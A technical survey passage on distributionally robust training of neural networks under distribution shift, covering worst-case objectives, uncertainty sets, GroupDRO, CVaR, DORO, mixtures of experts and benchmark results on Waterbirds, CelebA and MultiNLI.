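# Distributionally robust training of neural networks under distribution shift, and the problem of combining several experts

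## Distribution shift, worst-case training and experts

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a model, or making any other decision, when the probability distribution of future data is unknown. The designer specifies a set of candidate distributions and looks for the model whose highest expected loss across the set is as low as possible. Standard neural network training minimises the average loss over training examples from a single distribution. This works when new data resemble the training data, but often they differ. For example, a diagnostic model trained in some hospitals may be used in others, and a text classifier may be applied to topics missing from its training data. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift.

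Another response to the same problem is to train several specialized models, called experts, instead of a single model, and combine their outputs. This works only if the system can determine which expert suits each input.

### Why high average accuracy can mislead

Training to minimize average loss rewards any feature that predicts the label in the training data, even one irrelevant to the task. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the crowdsourced training data, words such as "never" appear so often in contradictions that a model can score well by spotting them. It then fails on contradictions that contain no negation. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists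 similar shortcuts, including image backgrounds and textures, rare words, and clinical heuristics in medical data.

Training makes the problem worse, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes. The network first uses the shortcut to fit the majority of examples correctly and confidently. The loss on those examples then flattens out, so they provide little gradient to push the network towards the features that really define the class. The network then overfits to the remaining minority of examples, on which the shortcut fails.

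Average accuracy barely falls when a model fails on a small part of the data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use for predicting hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues count 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. A model that got all of them wrong would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. In this literature, blond men are a group, meaning a labelled subset of the data, often one combination of class and background attribute. When Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CelebA, it reached 92.4% accuracy on test data like the training data and 50.5% on its worst group.

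### Subpopulation shift and domain shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, describes both main kinds of shift with one formula. Suppose that data come from several sources, called domains, and let $P_d$ be the distribution of domain $d$. The training data are a mixture of these distributions with weights $q_d^{\text{train}}$, and the test data are a mixture with weights $q_d^{\text{test}}$.

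In a subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also occurs in training, but the proportions differ. For example, a hair-colour tagger might be trained on few blond men and then used on a population with many. Performance is therefore usually measured by the error on the group where the model does worst.

In a domain shift, none of the test domains appear in training. Koh and colleagues call the task of handling such a shift domain generalisation, and some papers say "environment" instead of "domain". The standard example is a hospital whose data the model has never seen. Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides for detecting tumours, has training images from three hospitals and test images from another. On this dataset, Li and colleagues' ordinary classifier fell from 95.2% on the familiar hospitals to 78.3% on the new one. *NeuroPlast*, a medical imaging study, reports that a skin-cancer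 model trained on images from Vienna dropped from 81.7% to 65.2% when tested on images from Barcelona, where it missed more than four in five melanomas.

Real cases do not always fit just one kind of shift. A domain may be present in training but extremely rare. In the satellite images of WILDS, the training and test sets cover the same regions but different years, which combines both kinds of shift.

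Collecting more training data only partly solves the problem of distribution shift. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to distinguish human, machine-written and mixed text. Accuracy was 93.7% on familiar academic domains and 72.7% on an unseen one. In related tests with only human and machine labels, accuracy on a held-out dataset was far below its usual level even after training on several datasets at once. Labelled examples from the unseen domain helped far more, raising the 72.7% to 91.5%, but such examples may not be available for a deployed detector.

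### The average objective and the worst-case objective

Average training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model, $n$ is the number of training examples, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input and $y_i$ its correct label. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's prediction for $x_i$ gets worse. DRO replaces the average with a maximum over distributions:

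$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set, $Q$ is one distribution in it, and $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}$ is the expected value when inputs and labels come from $Q$. The model's parameters stay fixed while the maximum is taken over $\mathcal{Q}$, so the same parameters have to serve for every distribution in the set. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training data's distribution, the formula reduces to ERM.

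An invented case shows how the choices can part. Let group A make up 95% of the training data and group B 5%.

| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.145 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.205 | 0.30 |

ERM selects model 1. DRO over the two groups selects model 2, which has a lower loss on B but a higher average loss. Whether model 2 is the better choice depends on how likely the test data are to contain many more examples of B, and the training data alone are not enough to determine that.

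### From stock-keeping to neural networks

Researchers in optimisation used worst-case reasoning well before those in machine learning did. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the history in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. In 1955 Beale and Dantzig independently introduced stochastic programming, which minimises expected loss under a distribution assumed to be known. ERM rests on the same principle. Herbert Scarf dropped that assumption in 1958. In his model, a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand decides how much stock to order by preparing for the worst distribution consistent with them. Kuhn and colleagues credit this work with founding DRO.

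Robust optimisation proper began with Soyster in 1973. It uses no probabilities and guards against the worst value in a set of possible values, which can make its solutions too cautious to be useful. Several groups revived the idea in the late 1990s after long neglect. DRO sits between the two traditions because it keeps probabilities but allows for error in them.

Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so Scarf's kind of set can include distributions that ample data would rule out. Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) and Wang, Glynn and Ye (2016) therefore built sets around the observed data, which suited machine learning, where data are plentiful. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes DRO as a widely studied protection against a mismatch between training and target data, and notes that ERM does not protect against it.

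### Balls around the training distribution

An uncertainty set of this type contains every distribution within a chosen distance $r$ of the training data. The choice of distance measure strongly affects which distribution shifts the set protects against.

An f-divergence compares probabilities point by point. Let $Q$ give weight $q_i$ to training example $i$, where ordinary averaging would give $1/n$. The divergence is then

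$$D_f(Q,\hat P)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(n q_i),$$

where $\hat P$ is the distribution of the training data and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(s)=s\log s-s+1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(s)=(s-1)^2$ gives Pearson's chi-squared divergence. In the restricted form that Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced, which is the common one, such a ball can only reweight examples already in the data. It cannot add an image from a new hospital.

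Such balls become pessimistic quickly as their radius grows. Under the chi-squared divergence, a ball of radius 1 already contains the distribution that discards any half of the examples and doubles the weight of the other half. The worst case therefore includes a distribution made up entirely of the half that the model finds hardest. Conditional value at risk, a closely related objective, averages the loss over the hardest fraction of examples. Sagawa and colleagues warn that divergence balls can produce models fitted to implausible worst cases.

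Kuhn and colleagues explain the Wasserstein distance by picturing two distributions as piles of sand. The distance is based on the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where the work of moving a unit of sand depends on where it starts and ends. Because sand can be moved anywhere, a Wasserstein ball around a finite sample also contains distributions that put probability on unobserved inputs. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) makes this its main argument against Kullback–Leibler balls. If the true distribution is continuous, a Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample never contains it, whereas a well-calibrated Wasserstein ball can.

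A ball around the training distribution can include unseen inputs but still miss the ones the model will meet in use. A ball that allows small changes to pixel values corresponds to adversarial robustness, which is resistance to perturbations designed to cause errors. A new hospital's staining procedure may change a slide's pixel values much more than this, and a ball large enough to include those changes would also include many meaningless images.

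### Mixtures of known groups

A set built from groups uses what the designer knows about the likely shifts. Let the training data contain $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. The uncertainty set of GroupDRO, the version that Sagawa and colleagues applied to large neural networks, contains all their mixtures:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gP_g\ :\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g=1\Big\}.$$

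This set is much smaller than a divergence ball. On CelebA, a ball can vary the weight of each of the 162,770 images separately. Dividing the images by hair colour and gender gives four groups, whose proportions must sum to one, so only three can vary freely.

The set is still infinite, yet finding its worst member takes only $m$ numbers. Fix a model and write $L_g$ for its expected loss on group $g$. Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so the loss on a mixture is $\sum_g q_gL_g$, a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Putting all the weight on the group with the largest loss attains that value, and hence

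$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]=\max_{g}L_g.$$

Model 1 in the table above has loss $0.1+0.9q$ on a mixture with share $q$ of group B, so its loss rises linearly to its maximum at $q=1$, where the mixture contains only group B.

The argument holds for a fixed model. As training changes the parameters, another group may become the worst one, so training on a single group throughout would be a mistake. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) proves that robust learning over training environments is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of their errors. DRO thus resembles ERM with different weights, which are determined by the worst-case problem.

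If the loss is at most 0.3 on every group, it is at most 0.3 on every mixture of them, but it can be higher on a distribution that no mixture can produce. Suppose that cows stand on grass in 90% of the cow photographs from one source and 80% of those from another. In every mixture of the two, the figure is between 80% and 90%. A seaside source with a figure of 10% is outside that range. A model that relies on grass may satisfy the worst-case objective and still fail on the seaside photographs, because the objective places no limit on the loss there. In the terms of the 2021 work, robust optimisation interpolates between training environments, but a new domain can require extrapolation.

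*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) tries to go beyond the boundary by allowing some of the weights $q_g$ to be negative. This penalises differences in loss between domains, on the assumption that variation among the training domains may indicate larger variation at test time. Such weights can correspond to "distributions" with negative probabilities. The method can also force a model to do equally badly on every domain when one is merely noisier than the rest.

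### Experts, heads and gates

DRO over groups still trains one model for all of them, and sometimes no single model can perform well on every group. *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, from concept shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs. Under concept shift, the same input may have different correct answers in different domains, and a function that receives only the input must then be wrong in at least one of them.

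Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, started from a related difficulty. When one network learns several subtasks, adjustments for one interfere with what it has learned for another. They replaced it with several expert networks and a gating network. An expert is a model, or part of one, meant to be good on one domain or kind of input. A gate, or router, is a function that assigns each expert a weight for each input. Theirs computes a score $s_j$ for every expert and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

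$$p_j=\frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_i\exp(s_i)}.$$

Whether the experts specialise depends on the error used to train them. If the error compares the correct output $d$ with a blend of the expert outputs $o_i$ weighted by $p_i$, $\|d-\sum_i p_io_i\|^2$, each expert learns to cancel the others' errors, and many take part in every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead penalised each expert for its own error, using $\sum_i p_i\|d-o_i\|^2$. Training then raises an expert's weight on cases where it does better than the weighted average and lowers it where it does worse. Their experiments used a logarithmic variant that concentrates early learning on whichever expert already fits best.

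On a small task with four vowels, the mixtures and single networks both classified 90% of test cases correctly, but the mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data. Nowlan and Hinton (1991) found a larger advantage on a harder test with ten vowels in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*. They trained on 65 speakers and tested on ten others. The basic inputs were two formants, the resonant frequencies that distinguish vowels. In the mixtures, only the gate received any further information about the speaker, while the single network received all the inputs.

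| Information beyond the formants | Mixture error | Single-network error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| Man, woman or child | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| Speaker's formant range | 12.8% | 16.2% |
| Both | 6.2% | 16.1% |

How the experts specialised also depended on the gate's input. They specialised by tongue position when the gate received only formants, and roughly by men, women and children when it received the speaker's identity. These speakers were new individuals from categories seen in training, so the results provide little evidence about categories absent from training.

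An expert can be just the head of a network, which is the last layer or layers that turn features into a prediction. For example, the text detector of Shen and colleagues has one linear head on top of RoBERTa. Several heads on the same features can serve as experts, one for each training domain, and add little computation.

### Who answers when the domain is unknown?

With a domain label attached to each input, combination is easy: use the expert for that domain. Without one, a system with $K$ experts $f_1,\dots,f_K$ has to form something like

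$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(x)f_k(x),$$

with non-negative weights $w_k(x)$ that sum to one and depend only on the input $x$.

Weighting all experts equally avoids having to choose between them, but it lets experts with no relevant training dilute the one that has it. Following the most confident expert is risky because confidence can be misplaced under distribution shift. For example, the detectors of Shen and colleagues labelled much human writing from unseen domains as machine-written with near certainty. A trained gate can do better on familiar domains, but it is fitted to the same training data as the experts, so a new domain can mislead it in the same way.

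Nowlan and Hinton faced this problem because their gate relied on speaker identity, which was no use for new speakers. They used three labelled utterances from each new speaker to choose an expert, then tested it on that speaker's other seventeen, and the error was 6.4%. A deployed system often has no labelled examples from its new domain, so it must decide how to weight the experts from the input alone while keeping the loss low even in the domain where it performs worst.

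## Worst-case training without group labels

GroupDRO needs a group label for every training example. Many datasets lack these labels, because nobody recorded the relevant attribute or nobody knew it would matter. The designer then has only the pooled examples and the model's loss on each. Most methods for this situation treat a high loss as a clue that an example belongs to a neglected group.

### The worst fraction of the examples

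Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. Let $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ be the model's losses on $n$ examples. CVaR is the highest weighted loss that any weights $q_i$ can produce under a cap on each weight:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\ell_i\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i=1.$$

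The maximizing weighting puts as much weight as the cap allows on the largest losses. If $\alpha n$ is not a whole number, the last example included gets a partial weight.

The dual formula replaces the $n$ weights with a single threshold $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big\},$$

where $(z)_+$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. To see why, note that a weighted loss equals $\eta$ plus the weighted average of $\ell_i-\eta$. Dropping the negative terms and raising every weight to its cap can only increase this sum, so the expression in braces is at least as large as CVaR for every $\eta$. The two are equal when $\eta$ lies at the boundary between the worst fraction and the rest.

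If ten examples have losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0, their mean loss is 0.6. With $\alpha=0.2$, CVaR is the mean of the two largest losses, which is 1.7. The dual formula gives the same value with the threshold $\eta=0.8$. The two largest losses exceed this threshold by 0.6 and 1.2, the sum of these excesses divided by $\alpha n=2$ is 0.9, and adding the threshold gives 1.7. Thresholds of 0.5 and 1.6 give 1.85 and 1.8, both above the minimum of 1.7.

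CVaR bounds the average loss of any large enough group, even if the group is unknown. If a group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, its own average gives each member a weight of at most $1/(\alpha n)$, which the cap on the weights allows. That average is therefore among the candidates in the maximum, so the group's average loss cannot exceed CVaR. The designer needs to know only a lower limit on the size of the groups. The bound can be loose because the worst examples may come from several groups and have nothing in common except high losses.

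### Reweighting by loss in a divergence ball

An f-divergence ball works in much the same way, with a limit on the weights as a whole instead of a cap on each. For a chi-squared ball of radius $r$, the dual formula is

$$\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+r}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big\}.$$

Examples with losses below the best threshold get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to how far their losses exceed it. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, every example keeps some weight, proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\gamma)$, and $\gamma$ gets smaller as the ball gets larger.

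The table applies these rules to the ten losses. A ball of radius 4 is just large enough to contain every distribution that puts half the weight on each of two examples.

| Loss of example | Weight in ERM | Weight in CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ | Weight in chi-squared ball, $r=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10% | 50% | 62.2% |
| 1.4 | 10% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0 | 4.5% |
| Each of the other seven | 10% | 0 | 0 |
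| **Weighted loss** | **0.60** | **1.70** | **1.75** |

In training, the computer calculates the losses on a batch of examples, finds the worst-case weights for those examples, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. These weights change as the model changes. The method adds little computation to ordinary training and requires no information about the examples beyond their labels.

### Protecting minorities that nobody has identified

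Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, applied the chi-squared ball to services that retrain on their users' data. A speech recogniser that works badly for speakers with a minority accent may drive them away. The next training set then contains fewer of them, and the next model may work even worse for them.

They prove that if the smallest group has share $\alpha$, the worst-case loss over a ball of radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ is an upper limit on every group's loss. This radius is large. For $\alpha=0.2$ it is 16, which would allow all the weight to fall on the single worst of the ten examples above. The limit is close to the true worst-group loss when members of a group have similar losses. It is loose when a group with low average loss contains a small fraction of examples with very high losses, because training then concentrates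 on those examples.

For neural networks, they suggest treating the threshold $\eta$ as a hyperparameter and minimising the average of $(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2$, which requires only a small change to existing training code.

Their simulation had two groups of equal size, each gaining 1,000 new users per round, and users left in proportion to the error rate they experienced. One linear classifier could serve both groups well, but the best classifier for either group was no better than chance on the other. ERM began with similar accuracy on both. Random fluctuations then made one group slightly smaller, ERM favoured the larger one, and in most runs accuracy on the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80%.

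In a second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple autocomplete models, which predict the next word from the previous one, on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. They trained one ordinary and one robust model for each of five proportions of the two dialects. Each of 1,000 human participants then retyped ten tweets in an assigned dialect with the help of one model, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the user population would develop. Robust training raised median satisfaction in the minority group from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight loss for users of Standard-American English.

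These gains are encouraging, but the experiment did not observe a real user population shrinking or recovering, and participants typed tweets chosen for them. Their comments suggest that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, which may explain part of the result. Hashimoto and colleagues also advise against using the method for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, where the people for whom the model has high losses may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

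### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

Classification poses a further problem, which Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) set out in three theorems in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* A classifier's users care about errors, so the natural loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With this loss, the worst-case weights can only move weight from right answers to wrong ones. If a model errs on 4% of the examples, its error rate on the worst fifth of the data is 20%, and if it errs on 6%, that rate is 30%. The model with fewer errors on average therefore also does better in the worst case, whichever groups its errors fall on. The first theorem establishes this for every f-divergence ball, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. Once it reaches 100%, the objective cannot distinguish between models.

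Training uses a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, and for this case the second theorem makes strong assumptions:

- the model can represent any function of the input;
- the true training distribution is known, so that there is no sampling error;
- the function $f$ that defines the divergence is differentiable;
- the loss treats all classes alike, and its ordinary minimisation gives the classifier with the fewest errors.

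At least one solution of the robust problem then predicts the most probable label for each input under the training distribution, as ideal ERM does. This is because the robust objective gives more weight to higher losses. If a model favoured the rarer label for some input, the more common label would have the higher loss and gain even more weight, so swapping the two predictions would reduce the worst-case loss.

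The third theorem covers real networks, which have limited data and capacity, when the output is a single number, as in binary classification. Any stationary point of robust training, where the gradient is zero, is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one that grows faster on badly fitted examples. A steeper loss can change the classifier, as it did in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, where one straight line had to serve two groups. In general, though, it has no particular tendency to make the classifier robust to shifts, and it makes training more sensitive to outliers.

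Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to allowing each example its own weight. They have the user sort the training data into categories, for example by time or place of collection, and they assume that only the proportions of the categories will change, so all examples in a category share one weight. GroupDRO uses the same idea but doesn't limit how much the proportions can change.

They tested linear models on four datasets in which they had merged the original classes into broader ones and kept the originals as categories. On the letter-recognition dataset, ERM had an average error of 17.5% and an error of 52.1% under the worst allowed change in proportions. The unstructured ball did worse than ERM on both measures in all four datasets, with errors of 28.0% and 60.1% on letter recognition. There, the structured method reduced the worst-case error to 43.0% but had an average error of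 34.2%. It also requires someone to supply the categories, which gives up the original aim of training without group labels.

### Neglected examples and wrong labels

A blond man whom a model misclassifies as dark-haired has a high loss, and so does a dark-haired woman whom an annotator mislabeled as blonde. The loss alone does not distinguish the two cases, so a worst-case objective gives extra weight to both. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could both protect unknown groups and resist such outliers.

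In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) examined the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. With 5,049 training examples and a small neural network, CVaR and chi-squared training gave lower accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated from one epoch to the next. The training loss fell steadily, so the optimiser was working. They then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both robust methods became stable and performed well.

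A weakness of this test is that removing high-loss examples may also remove members of neglected groups. In a second test that avoids this problem, Zhai and colleagues randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM's performance dropped only slightly, while both robust methods became much less accurate and unstable again.

Their method, DORO, discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies CVaR or the chi-squared objective to the rest. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it would drop the loss of 2.0 from the ten examples above. The worst fifth of the remaining nine (1.8 examples) consists of the loss of 1.4 and four-fifths of the loss of 0.8, so CVaR falls from 1.7 to 1.13. Discarded examples can return in a later pass if their losses have fallen.

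Zhai and colleagues tested it on CelebA and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. They defined 16 overlapping groups in each dataset, so the CelebA figures cannot be compared with results for the usual four groups. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
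| ERM | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with trimming | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

Trimming helped CVaR most. On CelebA, it recovered ten points of average accuracy and added almost six points of worst-group accuracy, while the gain for the chi-squared objective was smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Trimming also reduced the instability. The standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy between passes on CelebA fell from 21.5 points to 16.8, still above ERM's 8.6.

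The theory gives limited support to these results. Zhai and colleagues prove that a small trimmed objective implies a small worst-group loss, but only up to an error term of $3\sigma\alpha^{-1}\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$, where $\sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square loss. This term is about $27\sigma$ when $\alpha$ is 0.008, roughly the share of the smallest group in CelebA, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, the best trimming fraction in one of their experiments. That is too large for a useful guarantee. The best $\alpha$ on CelebA was between 0.1 and 0.25, far above the smallest group's share, so the original guarantee for CVaR does not cover that group either.

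Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extended the same design to models that predict how long patients survive. Standard losses for these models compare each patient with others still at risk, so examples don't have individual losses to sort by. Their algorithm therefore learns two sets of weights by gradient steps, one to reduce the influence of likely outliers and one to emphasise the hardest subpopulation among the remaining examples. For ordinary losses, the formulation includes DORO's version of CVaR as a special case. They report much better worst-group performance on two survival benchmarks.

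### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

Wasserstein sets also need no group labels, but their worst case shifts the inputs themselves. Finding the worst distribution in such a ball is usually too expensive for a neural network, so practical methods approximate it. A small shift in an input changes the loss by roughly the size of the shift times the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. A penalty on this gradient can therefore stand in for the maximum:

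$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i+\rho\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x\ell_i\|.$$

Here $\rho$ sets the ball's radius. The theory behind the approximation applies to small balls, whose radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample size $n$ grows.

In *DRO-Augment Framework*, Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis (2025) added this penalty to three kinds of data augmentation, a technique that trains a network on altered copies of the training images. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, AugMix combines several random alterations of one image, and NoisyMix blends internal features and adds noise. The researchers trained networks on clean images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, and tested them on versions corrupted in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity.

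| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.9% |
| Mixup | 95.4% | 79.7% | 52.6% |
| Mixup with penalty | 95.0% | 81.2% | 54.1% |
| AugMix | 95.6% | 87.1% | 61.3% |
| AugMix with penalty | 96.1% | 88.2% | 62.8% |
| NoisyMix | 95.4% | 91.2% | 71.0% |
| NoisyMix with penalty | 95.2% | 91.7% | 71.6% |

The penalty raised accuracy on corrupted images by 0.5 to 1.5 points, while augmentation alone raised it by 5 to 23. In one case the penalty did harm, reducing Mixup's accuracy on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images at the highest severity from 65.1% to 61.2%. It helped more against adversarial attacks, adding about 7 points on average for handwritten digits and 5 for pictures of clothing. This fits the link between Wasserstein balls and adversarial robustness. The experiments did not measure accuracy by group,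 so they provide no evidence that the penalty protects minority groups.

Wasserstein training is also vulnerable to corrupted training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm that works when an adversary has replaced a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples. It estimates the worst-case loss to within an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The proof assumes a convex loss applied to a linear function of the input, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

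### Choosing a model without group labels

The accuracies reported for DORO depend on group labels in the validation set. Zhai and colleagues trained without group labels, but used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the settings and the best checkpoint. They also tried choosing the checkpoint by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with $\alpha=0.2$ for all the robust methods.

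| Method | Chosen with group labels | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% |
| CVaR with trimming | 72.2% | 45.4% |
| Chi-squared | 63.4% | 20.7% |
| Chi-squared with trimming | 65.4% | 22.1% |

Without group labels, trimmed CVaR lost all of its advantage over ERM, and the chi-squared methods fell far behind. ERM also ranked first when models were selected by lowest CVaR on the validation data, with or without trimming. Zhai and colleagues connect this to the first theorem of Hu and colleagues. If nothing is known about the groups, no selection rule is guaranteed to do better than selecting by average accuracy, because for any rule there are groups on which it does no better.

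Much recent work first guesses the groups and then trains as if the guesses were labels. In the typical procedure, as *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes it, a first model identifies likely worst-group examples, for instance by their losses, and GroupDRO or a similar method then uses the resulting groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) applies a version of this to large pretrained models for tabular data, grouping examples by their combination of class and cluster. Such groups restore the structure that Hu and colleagues called for, but how useful they are depends on whether they match the groups that matter when the model is used.

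Methods that train without group labels often still use them to select the final model. *ProME* (2026) builds its training groups without true group labels but chooses the model with a group-labelled validation set. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares methods using the version of each with the best worst-group accuracy, including methods that train without group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses no group labels for training or validation. It reports higher worst-group accuracy than methods that need group labels for selection, including Just Train Twice, which retrains with extra weight on the examples that a first model got wrong.

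## GroupDRO on bird, face and sentence data

When every training example has a group label, GroupDRO can minimise the loss of the worst group directly. Sagawa and colleagues found that for large networks this often worked well only when they also prevented the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Their three test datasets have become standard benchmarks for worst-group accuracy.

### Three datasets with a shortcut in each

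In each dataset, every combination of the label and a shortcut attribute forms a group.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of the photographs in CUB, a collection labelled by species, and pasting them onto backgrounds from Places, a collection of scenes. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in front of a forest, so a model can use the background as a shortcut.

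In CelebA, the label is blond or dark hair and the attribute is gender. MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset whose labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Its attribute is whether the second sentence of a pair contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". About 76% of the training pairs with one of these words are contradictions.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists the size of every group. The smallest training group in each dataset is in bold.

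| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,225 |
| | **Waterbird on land** | **56** | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| | Dark-haired man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| | **Blond man** | **1,387** | 180 |
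| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 34,597 |
| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 6,655 |
| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 40,496 |
| | **Entailment, negation** | **1,521** | 886 |
| | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 39,930 |
| | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1,148 |

The smallest group makes up 1.2% of the 4,795 training examples in Waterbirds, 0.9% of the 162,770 in CelebA and 0.7% of the 206,175 in MultiNLI.

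The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so a single image changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data. The validation set is balanced in the same way, with 133 waterbirds on land compared with 56 in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that choosing settings for the worst group would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data. Some Waterbirds labels are wrong, and Hill and colleagues left them uncorrected, as is standard.

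### How the group weights move

GroupDRO keeps one weight $q_g$ for each group, starting with equal weights, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for every group, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size. Then rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
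3. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by the group's new weight:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell.$$

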